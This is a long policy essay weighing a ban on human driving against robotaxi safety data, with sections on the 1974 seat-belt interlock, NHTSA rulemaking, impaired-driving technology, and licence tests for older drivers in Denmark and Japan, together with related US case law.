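A threshold of 10% seems much too low for a ban. If human drivers were only 10% riskier than self-driving cars, each human driver would add about one injury crash every 290 years. Driving at dusk instead of at noon presumably raises a person's risk by more than 10%, and nobody proposes to ban driving at dusk.

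Very large safety ratios can also be misleading, because they exaggerate how much a safer car would strengthen the case for a ban. A car ten times safer than a person avoids 90% of crashes, and a car a thousand times safer avoids 99.9%, which is only about a tenth more. Waymo's cars already avoid 82% of injury crashes. Even if they never crashed, the time between a human driver's extra crashes would only fall from 32 years to 27.

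Anyone who would ban human driving once self-driving cars were a thousand times safer should be nearly ready to ban it for Waymo's current cars, if those were cheap and available everywhere. Those who think one extra injury crash in 32 years is too little to justify a ban shouldn't change their minds when the cars become perfect. A sensible threshold for a ban would be a number of avoidable injuries per mile, weighed against what people would have to give up.

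### What about careful drivers?

Premise 2 compares the computer with an average driver, but CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Vehicles Don't Need To Be Mandatory* (2021) correctly objects that not all drivers are the same. The argument gives no reason to ban the rare driver who can match a Waymo.

Sparrow and Howard accept that a car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, but they expect engineers to close that gap quickly. Until then, they think governments should save as many lives as possible, even if some careful people are slightly worse off. Waymo's record suggests they were right about the engineering, at least on city streets. Even a driver twice as safe as average would add an injury crash about every 80 years.

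A fairer policy would exempt people who can prove that they drive as safely as the computer, but that is hard to prove. Slotkin (2026) notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that nearly every driver believes they are above average, so people's own opinions are no guide. A clean record isn't much better evidence, because an exactly average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year has about a 69% chance of going ten years without an injury crash. An exemption would have to rely on something more informative, such as a demanding test or a device that records how the person drives.

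### Driving as a liberty

People value cars for the freedom to go where they like when they like, and for the freedom to control the car themselves. Engineering Ethics Blog (2019) says the freedom to travel reshaped American life, especially for women. A self-driving car that was always available would mostly preserve that freedom and extend it to people who can't drive, but a ban on human driving would take away the freedom to control the car.

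Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, take the second loss seriously. They describe driving as one of the most widely shared human experiences, in which all sorts of people have to accommodate one another on the same roads. They still favour a ban, but would introduce it gradually because of these losses.

Bhargava and Berkey are less sympathetic. They consider giving up the pleasure of driving a modest loss, and point out that nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for driving drunk. People could still drive on private roads and racetracks. Müller and Gogoll would ban manual driving only from "regular traffic", and they end by proposing a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving. An article in The Conversation suggests special areas for driving, comparing it to smoking, which many people also enjoy but the law bans in public places.

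Driving on a track would satisfy someone who likes cornering fast, but not someone who likes driving to the coast. It might be better to let people steer on ordinary roads while a computer stops them from doing anything dangerous. That could preserve much of the pleasure, but it would need a safety record separate from that of fully self-driving cars.

Some people would also be frightened in a car with no driver. Verdict compares them with people who are afraid of flying, whom governments allow to drive even though flying is safer. It concludes that saving tens of thousands of lives a year outweighs the fear of driverless cars, which seems right if the ban would save that many.

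Libertarians have a more fundamental objection. On a common reading of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the state may forbid only what violates other people's rights. Suppose one person drives to work instead of taking a self-driving car, and another drives for fun when they could have stayed at home. The person driving for fun adds the whole risk of driving, which is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the figures above. The commuter adds only the difference between driving and riding in a self-driving car, which is 3.10. So if the drive for fun violates nobody's rights, the drive to work doesn't either.

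Bhargava and Berkey would reply that driving for fun is often wrong too, even today. Few people will agree, but the answer is consistent. Müller and Gogoll deny that the risk from traffic is negligible, and argue that people don't accept such risks without compensation. Pedestrians presumably put up with traffic because they benefit from it in other ways, and they would get the same benefits from safer cars.

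The libertarian argument seems convincing for a single trip but less so for a law. A 20-mile drive has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of ending in an injury crash, and it is hard to believe that a careful driver wrongs anyone by taking it. But a law covers everyone's trips, and 13,000 such drives would result in about one injury crash on average.

Some drivers want legal protection before anyone proposes a ban. The writer Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association in 2018 to campaign for keeping steering wheels in cars and for a constitutional amendment protecting the right to drive. Such an amendment would greatly change the law, since American courts have mostly treated driving as something a state may license.

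### People with no good alternative

A ban would hurt people most where robotaxis are expensive or don't exist. Bhargava and Berkey agree that it would be unacceptable to ban driving as soon as self-driving cars reached the market, because many people couldn't afford to replace their current car. They also apply the cost condition to each person separately. A trip that costs 25% more might be a modest expense for a rich person but a serious one for a poor person, so the rich person could have a duty to stop driving even if the poor person didn't.

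This makes sense ethically but is difficult to turn into law, because police can't check a driver's household budget at the roadside. A government could subsidise fares, and The Conversation suggests charging people according to their ability to pay. A government could also limit the ban to places with a good, cheap service. Turner similarly says that public transport may be a real alternative in a city but not in the countryside.

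A geographical limit would also fit the evidence better, since Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only city streets. But people driving in from outside the area would need somewhere to leave their cars, and those on low incomes who live far from their jobs would probably suffer most. A ban would also protect poor people, because those who can't afford a car still have to walk and cycle among cars.

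### Depending on a few companies

A safety record also doesn't show what it would be like to depend on a handful of companies for every trip. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* notes that many people like driving a car with no software, no cameras all around it and no large corporation involved. Seidman and Gaon mention the anonymity of a private car, although they think it also encourages people to behave badly.

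Privacy law could limit what companies record and who sees it, and a personal self-driving car could store its trip records without sending them to anyone. Tesla already collects data from cars that its customers drive, so privacy is at risk even without a ban on human driving. But people who dislike one company's practices can currently buy an older car, which they couldn't drive on public roads after a ban.

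Dependence also makes a city more vulnerable to failures. In December 2025 a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Slotkin writes that Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stopped in clusters at intersections while human drivers went around them.

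Nobody was hurt, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night. Slotkin reasonably complains that the news covered the stopped cars but not the day's road deaths. But people could drive around the stopped cars only because the city still allowed human driving. A government that banned it would have to either require companies to prove that they could keep traffic moving in a blackout or an evacuation, or let people take over in an emergency.

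### Could a smaller measure do most of the work?

The Argument opposes a ban and instead proposes being much stricter with dangerous drivers. Courts sometimes let repeat drunk drivers keep their licences because the drivers have no other way to get to work. If self-driving cars could take them there, judges would no longer have to choose between ruining someone's life and letting a dangerous person drive.

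Moving only the most dangerous drivers into self-driving cars could prevent a large share of crashes. In the earlier example, nine in ten drivers have one crash per million miles and the tenth has 11. If self-driving cars crash 82% less than the average driver, a complete ban on human driving would prevent 82% of the crashes. Banning only the dangerous tenth from driving would prevent 53%, about two-thirds as many, and everyone else could keep driving.

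The real benefit would be smaller, because nobody can identify the dangerous tenth in advance and ordinary people also drive badly at times. Distracted driving killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, according to Skeptic, and anyone with a phone can be distracted. Even so, it seems sensible to start with people who have already shown they are dangerous.

Most supporters of a ban would also start with milder measures. Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits for self-driving cars, a tax on ordinary cars and a scheme to buy them back from their owners. Once their conditions hold, they would ban sales of new human-driven cars for use on public roads but let people keep buying used ones for a time. Sparrow and Howard think a complete ban would be politically difficult while most cars still need a driver. They suggest banning manual controls in new cars, or making it illegal to manually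 drive a car that can drive itself.

Bhargava and Berkey favor a ban over weaker measures because self-driving cars may be safer when they interact mainly with one another. They cite an estimate that the cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On those figures, each percentage point gained between 50% and 90% would save nearly three times as many lives as each of the first ten.

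Waymo's record makes this less persuasive. Saving 1,100 lives would cut American road deaths by only about 3%, which implies that the first tenth of self-driving cars will be only moderately safer than the cars they replace. Waymo's cars already have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, on streets full of human drivers. If other companies can match that, a country would get much of the benefit well before everyone stopped driving.

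### From driving to ownership

Even if every premise is true, a household can fully comply with the argument's conclusion by replacing its ordinary car with a self-driving one. Bhargava and Berkey say that their case doesn't depend on whether private ownership remains normal.

Sparrow and Howard want governments to discourage people from owning cars for private use, but they rely on further premises to justify this. They argue that shared self-driving cars could take passengers to trains and free land that cities now use for parking. They also worry that cheap, easy travel in private cars would increase the miles driven and cancel some of the environmental benefit.

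The Conversation goes further and proposes removing every kind of car except driverless taxis. According to the article, private cars stand idle 95% of the time, and towns could use the parking space for homes, cafés and wider pavements. It also predicts that using taxis will become cheaper than owning a car once they no longer need a paid driver.

These arguments for discouraging ownership don't need a safety advantage. A parked car takes up the same space whether a person or a computer drove it there. If human-driven taxis were cheap and plentiful enough to replace private cars, they would free the same parking spaces. Self-driving technology's role here is to lower the price of rides, so a government would need evidence about fares, waiting times and total miles, not crashes.

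### Who wants a ban now?

In 2025 and 2026, even enthusiasts for self-driving cars have mostly asked for less than a ban. Turner argues in a December 2025 paper that people will have a duty to stop driving once a safer alternative is affordable, accessible and equally useful. Turner allows for legal mandates if people are slow to switch, and cites seat belts, which only about 14% of Americans wore as late as 1984. Donnelly (2025) bases the title claim of *None of us should be driving cars anymore* on Waymo's crash data. Slotkin worries that public distrust is slowing adoption of a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

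The Argument attributes part of the resistance to self-driving cars to fear of a ban on human driving. Some people seem to expect the government to take their cars away as soon as robotaxis are safer, and the article responds with a promise that this won't happen. If the article is right about this fear, campaigning for a ban now could lead to more deaths by making voters less willing to allow self-driving cars. In the publication's September 2025 poll, 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban self-driving cars and only 28% wanted to allow them.

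No legislature appears to have considered a general ban on human driving. American legislators have been much more interested in restricting self-driving vehicles. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would require a licensed commercial driver to sit in any self-driving commercial vehicle and intervene when necessary, with fines that start at $1,000 and double with repeated offences. By May 2026, unions had blocked bills in at least eight states that would have helped self-driving companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

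The SELF DRIVE Act comes a little closer to Sparrow and Howard's idea of cars that people can't drive. It would let manufacturers leave out the steering wheel, as Bloomberg Government reported in February, but it wouldn't require them to, and nobody would have to buy such a car.

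## The American seat-belt interlock of 1974

In 1973 the US government required nearly all 1974 car models to have an interlock, a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Congress banned the requirement about 14 months after it took effect, even though belts save many lives.

### From belts to buzzers to interlocks

Federal rules had required belts in new cars since the late 1960s, but belt use was only 12 to 15%, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). NHTSA therefore wanted cars that protected people automatically, with airbags or with belts that closed by themselves. Airbags were at an early stage, and the public and politicians reacted badly. From January 1972 the agency let carmakers fit a warning light and a buzzer instead, and nearly all of them did.

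Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or buckling it behind the seat. NHTSA responded by requiring the interlock, from August 15, 1973, in any car without automatic protection. It meant the interlock as a stopgap until airbags were ready. Carmakers could have installed automatic protection instead, but they chose interlocks, according to a timeline from LSU Law.

Sensors detected whether anyone was sitting in the front seats, and the engine would start only if each front-seat occupant pulled out or latched the belt after sitting down. Owners could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt permanently buckled. If someone unfastened a belt during the trip, an alarm sounded but the car kept going.

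### Strong evidence for belts, thin evidence for the interlock

Seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%, and NHTSA estimates that they saved 147,000 lives between 1975 and 2001. These figures are based largely on later crashes, and in the early 1970s much of the public didn't believe that belts made them safer.

NHTSA had much less evidence that an interlock would get people to wear belts. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50% with a buzzer and on 56% with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers in each of these two groups said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

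The interlock then worked better than this study suggested. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with interlocks were wearing belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. If belts cut deaths by 45%, expected driver deaths fall from 0.87 (1 − 0.45 × 0.28) to 0.73 (1 − 0.45 × 0.59) of the number expected if nobody wore a belt, which is about 16% fewer deaths in the newer cars. The true figure may have been lower, since people who resist belts tend to crash more often and were probably the most eager to disable the device.

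### Why Congress ended it

Owners had some reasonable complaints. The belts were clumsy, the seat sensors were unreliable, and a driver couldn't leave the engine idling without buckling up. Some people learned to disconnect the system and others paid to have it disconnected, so belt use fell again over time. A New Jersey man sent NHTSA a sales letter in which a firm told owners of 1974 cars that the interlock was inconvenient and even unsafe. He protested that businesses were making money by defeating good laws.

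Congress changed the law on October 27, 1974. Under the U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard may not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using a belt interlock, or a buzzer that lasts longer than eight seconds. NHTSA deleted its requirement two days later. Carmakers could still install interlocks voluntarily, and the law let owners disable the ones they had, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*. Congress also gave itself 60 days to veto any future rule on airbags.

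The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock did little to increase belt use. In a later rental-car study, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no warning. Congress has since dropped the limit on buzzers, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* still bars safety standards from requiring a belt interlock.

Good safety evidence was not enough to make the rule politically acceptable. With belt use at 12 to 15%, the interlock forced roughly six in seven people to change a habit on every trip. A rule against human driving would force an even larger share to change today, because almost everyone who travels by car still relies on a human driver. The moral argument for such a rule would be stronger than it was for the interlock, but the interlock's critics mostly complained about the inconvenience.

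Governments eventually required people to wear belts. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to interlocks or belt laws by two to one. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but offered to consider dropping the requirement if states with belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for those laws, but missed Dole's deadline and had to fit airbags anyway. By 1992 state laws covered 93% of Americans, and by 2002 belt use had reached about 75%.

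This suggests that organised support matters as well as evidence. The industry had a commercial reason to want a rule for drivers instead of a rule for cars. Robotaxi companies might one day have a similar reason to support limits on human driving.

### Could NHTSA require self-driving cars?

NHTSA can require safety equipment in new cars, including belts, airbags and mirrors. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA’s Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) traces this power to a 1966 law. NHTSA could in principle require automation in the same way. Federal law requires a safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms.

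The requirement that standards meet the need for safety is the closest this law comes to requiring proof that computers drive better. NHTSA would need evidence that automation prevents crashes, and Waymo's record would help, at least for city streets, but the requirement doesn't set a statistical threshold. Congress also intended in 1966 that standards could be "technology forcing", meaning they could push companies to develop something better than what they already sold. The agency would therefore need good reasons based on evidence, but not conclusive proof from hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

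Courts can check those reasons, including when an agency wants to drop a rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not properly explained why it withdrew the rule on automatic protection.

An automation standard would currently fail the other two tests. Requiring every new car to drive itself isn't practicable when nobody sells households such a car and robotaxis work only in certain areas. NHTSA also couldn't write the standard in objective terms yet, because it is still planning its tests for automated driving, according to the federal government's Unified Agenda.

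Even a lawful standard might achieve little if it only required self-driving equipment. Cars had seat belts before 1974, but most people didn't wear them. Households might likewise buy self-driving cars and keep driving them by hand, unless the standard also required a lock on the manual controls. The 1974 law wouldn't prohibit such a lock, because it covers only seat belts, but its history is a good reason to expect opposition.

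### How long a new-car rule takes

A safety standard for new cars leaves existing ones alone, and the average American vehicle is more than 12 years old. The time it takes to replace them depends on how owners scrap their cars. If every car lasted exactly as long, an average age of 12 would mean a lifespan of 24 years, with one car in 24 replaced each year. If owners instead scrapped cars of any age at the same rate, an average age of 12 would mean that about a twelfth of cars left the road each year. Assuming steady sales, these are the shares of cars that would have the new equipment:

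| Years after the rule takes effect | Every car lasts 24 years | A twelfth of cars leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 35% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% |
| 15 | 63% | 73% |
| 20 | 83% | 82% |

Half of all cars would have the equipment after 8 to 12 years. Cars with the equipment would account for half of all miles driven somewhat sooner, because people tend to drive newer cars more.

Writing the rule also takes years. Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026. If Congress ordered an automation standard in 2027, NHTSA took three years to write it, and carmakers got five more to comply, the first cars required to meet it would arrive in 2035. The share of all cars with the equipment would reach half between 2043 and 2047.

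Slow turnover creates a political problem too, because buyers notice an unpopular device immediately while the safety benefit builds up over decades. Just before the 1974 models went on sale, a column in Automotive Fleet estimated that ordinary owners' yearly purchases equaled 8% of the country's cars. At that rate, the interlock reached only about a tenth of cars before Congress stopped it. Even if those cars had 16% fewer driver deaths, total driver deaths would have fallen by less than 2%.

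### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. It limits human control only for a moment, and careful drivers may go years without noticing it. Twenty carmakers voluntarily agreed to fit it and have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

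A 2024 federal standard requires much better performance from automatic emergency braking. The system must work at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a series of tests. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but on November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests showed that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for data on cars that brake when nothing is in the way.

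Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the extension. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group called it "an unnecessary delay" and found it confounding when the government is speeding up self-driving cars that also brake automatically. The comparison is a little unfair, because a robotaxi carries far more sensors than a cheap family car. But the delay does have a downside, because with 8 to 12 years of turnover, the stricter systems wouldn't reach half of all cars until about 2039 to 2043.

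### Technology to detect impaired drivers

Congress came much closer to reviving the interlock in 2021. It told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver, or a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, and then prevents or limits driving. "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the limit, about 30% of all road deaths.

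NHTSA's final rule was due by November 15, 2024. After the agency missed the deadline, Dingell and Lujan (2025), two members of Congress who support the rule, pressed it to act. NHTSA still hadn't formally proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). An attempt in Congress to block the mandate had failed by then (Hoodline, 2026).

NHTSA's main explanation is that the technology isn't accurate enough. Its 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, says the agency knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and the report says that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. That seems too low, since 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. At that error rate, a sober person who made 1,000 trips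 a year would be unable to drive normally once a year on average.

Drunk driving is also rare compared with sober driving. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes in 2020. If each was one trip, a system with 99.9% accuracy would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million. Nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober. For nine in ten stops to be correct, it could wrongly stop only about one sober trip in 16,000.

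Fix's worry that sober drivers will be left stranded is a serious objection on these figures. A car that stops in a traffic lane because it wrongly judges the driver to be drunk could also cause a crash. Online claims that the government will be able to switch off anyone's car remotely are much weaker. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, explains that these claims are false, and the law requires a system in the car that responds to the driver's condition.

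If the technology became accurate enough, sober drivers would rarely notice it, so it should be more acceptable than the 1974 interlock. States already require some convicted drunk drivers to use alcohol interlocks, which NHTSA describes as proven to work. For both this mandate and the braking standard, NHTSA has to show only that a particular device works well enough to prevent crashes, which is usually easier than showing that a computer could do all the driving more safely than people do.

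### Changing the car without discouraging ownership

These rules all apply to manufacturers of new cars. When Chrysler raised the issue of disconnecting interlocks after the 1974 law, NHTSA explained that its requirements covered installation at the factory, not what dealers or owners did later. The rules did not limit how many cars a household could own or how often it could use them.

If automation added several thousand dollars to the price of a new car, some households would keep their old car longer, which would slow the spread of the safer technology. But a cheap self-driving car might increase ownership, because people who can't drive would have a much better reason to buy one.

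## Licence tests for older drivers

A rule for new cars takes decades to reach every driver, but a licensing authority can stop somebody from driving at their next renewal. Many governments already have stricter renewal requirements for older people. Siren and Haustein (2015), in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, found that 21 of 27 EU countries asked for proof of fitness to drive at renewal. These tests restrict driving but not ownership, since someone who fails can keep the car and let a relative drive it. Researchers have also measured what happened after older people stopped driving, which gives some idea of what would happen if governments set stricter standards for human drivers more generally.

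### Results from Denmark and Japan

Danish drivers used to renew their licences at 70, 74, 76, 78 and 80, and every year after that, each time with a doctor's certificate. From May 2006 the doctor also had to give them a short dementia test, which included drawing a clock face. Siren and Meng (2010), in *Helbredsmæssig kontrol ved ældre bilisters kørekortfornyelse*, compared deaths in the 32 months before the change and the 32 months after it. They did the same for people aged 18 to 69, who didn't have to take the test.

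Japan has tested the cognition of drivers aged 75 and over since 2009, but at first a bad result had few consequences unless the driver later broke a traffic law. Since March 2017, drivers whose results suggest dementia have had to see a doctor before renewing their licence, and they lose it if they are diagnosed. Inada, Tomio and colleagues (2023) studied this change in *Association between mandatory cognitive testing for license renewal and motor vehicle collisions*, using police data from July 2012 to December 2019. For each month, they divided the collision rate of drivers aged 75 and over by the rate of those aged 70 to 74, who were too young for the test. Better roads or bad weather should affect both groups about equally and barely change the ratio, so if its trend changed after March 2017, the new rule is a likely cause.

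| | Denmark, from 2006 | Japan, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Older drivers | 82 in fatal crashes, up from 72 | 3,670 fewer collisions than expected |
| Older pedestrians and cyclists | 112 deaths, up from 81 (including moped riders) | 959 more injuries than expected |

Crashes among older drivers fell in Japan but not in Denmark. The Danish numbers are too small to rule out a real fall of about a quarter relative to younger drivers, so the test may have had a benefit that was not detected.

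In both countries, more older people were harmed outside cars. Deaths among older Danes travelling on foot, by bicycle or by moped rose by 38%, compared with 9% among younger people. The journal version of the study, *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, suggests that the test led people to switch from driving to less safe ways of travelling.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Siren and Meng's statistical test treats the earlier count of 81 deaths as exact, although chance affects that number too. Allowing for chance in both periods, if nothing had really changed, a rise this large would still occur about 4% of the time, and a gap this large between older and younger people about 20% of the time. Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara also object, in *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, that a simple before-and-after comparison can't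 establish much about causes.

The Japanese study is better because it covers more than 600,000 collisions and has a more careful design. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in collisions runs from 2,104 to 5,125, so the fall is probably real. The interval for extra injuries runs from 24 to 1,834, which only just excludes zero. Both changes are modest, roughly 1 to 2% of the totals for everyone over 70 in that period.

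An earlier change in Japan makes the rise in injuries more believable. Ichikawa and colleagues found that after the 2009 test began, injuries to women aged 75 to 84 who were walking or cycling rose relative to those of slightly younger women. Injuries rose similarly among men over 80, but only after 2012, when everyone had already taken the test once, so the test is a less convincing explanation for that rise.

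In Japan there was about one extra injury for every four collisions avoided. It's hard to say whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because a collision can hurt several people or nobody, and the totals don't show how badly anyone was hurt.

The benefits and harms also fell mostly on different people. Men accounted for 88% of the fall in collisions and women for 83% of the extra injuries, according to Streetsblog California's *Cognitive screenings for aging drivers cut some crashes* (2023). One possible reason is that when a husband stops driving, his wife loses her lift and has to walk or cycle. Injuries to car passengers aged 75 to 79 fell after the 2009 test, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

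### Whom the tests take off the road

Siren and Meng calculate that even a perfect dementia test would prevent few crashes. About one adult Dane in 1,500 dies or is seriously injured in traffic each year. If the risk for drivers with dementia is three times as high, or one in 500, and 8,000 people with severe dementia still drive, finding all of them and taking away their licences would prevent about 15 serious accidents a year. For each accident prevented, 499 people who wouldn't have had one that year would lose their licence.

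The figure of 499 makes the test look somewhat worse than it is, because people who keep their licence usually drive for more than a year. If each would otherwise have driven for five more years, the test would prevent one serious accident for every 100 people it stopped. Many people would still lose their mobility for each accident prevented, and real tests also misclassify some drivers.

The risk a driver poses to others depends on how much they drive as well as how badly. On the American city streets where Waymo operates, a driver with three times the average rate of injury crashes who covers only 4,000 miles a year would have one more injury crash than a Waymo about every 24 years. An average driver covering 10,000 miles a year would have one more about every 32 years. A frail person who drives only to the shops may therefore endanger others only slightly more than a healthy commuter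 whom no licence test would stop.

Tests also deter people who could have passed. Siren and Meng cite several studies in which women in particular gave up their licences while still fit to drive. *Cerebral gray matter volume identifies healthy older drivers with a critical decline* cites government figures showing that more than half of the older Japanese drivers in accidents had normal cognition, so a dementia test would have let them through.

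Siren and Haustein reviewed two decades of research and found no evidence that general screening by age makes roads safer. For example, Victoria was the only Australian state that didn't screen older drivers, and its older drivers had the lowest crash rate. Some narrower measures had better results. In Canada, older drivers with restricted licences, which can limit them to daylight or certain roads, were 87% less likely to cause a crash than other older drivers. Part of that difference must come from driving less, but they also kept their licences for longer.

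A restricted licence would work well alongside robotaxis. An older driver could drive to familiar places during the day and take a robotaxi at night, which would replace some of their riskiest driving without making them walk.

### Would robotaxis make it easier to take licences away?

Judges and legislators hesitate to take away licences because people need to get around. The Argument made this point about repeat drunk drivers, and it applies even more strongly to older people, who have usually done nothing wrong. Giving up driving can also damage their health. *The Risk of Functional Limitations After Driving Cessation Among Older Japanese Adults* cites a review that linked it to depression and worse general health. If a person who failed a test could order a cheap, safe ride at any time, losing the licence would be much less of a hardship, and a stricter test would be easier to justify.

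Robotaxis would also address the harm that the Danish and Japanese researchers found. Older people were hurt because they walked or cycled instead of driving, and robotaxis would let them travel by car again. In The Hospitalist, Inada and colleagues call for research on safe alternative transport, which robotaxis would provide.

This argument doesn't depend much on computers driving better than people. In 2006, Denmark could have given former drivers vouchers for ordinary taxis. A professional driver of average ability would have been safer than a driver with dementia, and the passenger would probably have been safer than on a bicycle. If robotaxis make rides cheaper and easier to find, that would be their main benefit here. Their safety advantage is an additional benefit to the passenger and everyone else on the street.

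The argument holds for few people at present because robotaxis serve few places. Inada told Streetsblog California that in most of Japan, as in the United States, people need a car to get around, and that older people who give up their licences often can't go on living in their homes. Robotaxi companies generally have the least reason to serve the places where losing a licence hurts most.

Even within a service area, some older people couldn't use a robotaxi easily. A robotaxi has no driver to fold a walking frame or help a passenger to the door. Some people don't have a smartphone, and others need a vehicle that takes a wheelchair. Waymo's ride totals show that there is demand, but not how many of the passengers had given up driving or how many are over 75. A legislature would need both figures before relying on robotaxis.

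It would also need to know about fares. If a ride costs $15 and an older person takes eight a week, the fares come to $6,240 a year. That might be less than the full cost of keeping a newer car, but it is a lot for somebody who owns an old one outright. A government that paid those fares for 500 people with dementia would spend about $3.1 million a year and, on Siren and Meng's figures, prevent about one serious accident a year. The spending might still be worthwhile, since the rides would also keep people healthier and less isolated.

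Robotaxis could justify stricter licence tests in a city with good service and affordable fares, but the tests would still need to be accurate. A safe driver who loses a licence by mistake is still harmed, even if robotaxis make the loss less painful.

### What American courts require

The leading American case on taking away licences is *Bell v. Burson* (1971). It involved a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car. He had no insurance, so the state told him to deposit $5,000 or lose his licence, and refused to consider whether the accident was his fault. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a licence may become essential to earning a living, and that a state can't take it away without due process, meaning a fair procedure. Georgia had to give him a hearing on whether a court was reasonably likely to hold him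 liable.

The ruling limits how a state applies a rule to one person, but has much less bearing on how strict the rule may be. The Court noted that Georgia could have refused licences to all uninsured motorists. By the same reasoning, a state could presumably make the driving test harder for everyone.

A state doesn't always have to hold a hearing before it takes away a licence. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a truck driver's licence after repeated convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough. It weighed the driver's interest in the licence, the risk of a mistake and the public interest, including the prompt removal of dangerous drivers. The risk of a mistake was low because the driver had been able to contest each conviction in court. The driver's interest was also weaker because Illinois offered special permits to people who would suffer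 hardship.

A cheap robotaxi service might weaken that interest further, so a court could become more willing to let a state revoke a licence before holding a hearing. But a brief dementia test is much more likely to be wrong than a list of convictions. A state that revoked licences on the test alone would have a weaker case than one that, like Japan, required a doctor's diagnosis.

Drivers have had little success in claiming a right to drive. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), California refused to renew the licence of a man who wouldn't provide his social security number for religious reasons. He argued that this violated his constitutional right to travel between states. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that he had no fundamental right to drive and that losing one way of travelling didn't take away his right to travel. It quoted a Rhode Island ruling that a person without a licence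 can still take public transport or ride with somebody else.

A stricter licence test for older drivers usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. Courts apply their most demanding standard, strict scrutiny, only when a law restricts a fundamental right or targets what they call a suspect class, as the appeals ruling in *Doe v. Edgar* explains. Driving isn't a fundamental right, and the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976) that age isn't a suspect class. Georgia's supreme court applied the rational-connection standard to a driver with a revoked Florida licence, in a ruling published by FindLaw.

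Road safety is a legitimate purpose, and health problems that affect driving become more common with age. A state could probably defend a stricter test on that basis without showing that the test reduces crashes, let alone that a computer drives better. The Danish results are a good reason for a legislature to reject a dementia test, but probably not enough for a court to strike one down.

State law can be stricter about individual cases. Alexi, a legal research site, quotes a California ruling that keeping an issued licence is a "fundamental right" when courts decide how closely to review a suspension. Courts therefore examine the evidence more closely, but drivers don't gain a right to an easier test.

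Proof that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers would matter if a legislature wrote that comparison into the law. Suppose a state revoked the licence of anyone who drove less safely than a robotaxi. Under *Bell v. Burson*, a hearing must consider any fact essential to the decision, so drivers could demand a chance to show how safely they drove. The state would need a reliable way to measure one person's crash risk, which is much harder than measuring a fleet's. A test of eyesight or reaction time would avoid this problem because it wouldn't compare drivers with robotaxis.

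### New rules in Britain and the EU

British drivers must renew their licences every three years from the age of 70, but they don't have to prove that they can see well enough to drive, according to Age UK (2026), a charity for older people. In January 2026 the Department for Transport proposed mandatory eyesight tests at renewal. The Association of Optometrists' *Consultation on mandatory sight testing for older drivers launched* (2026) lists other proposals from the same day, including a lower alcohol limit and a minimum learning period for new drivers.

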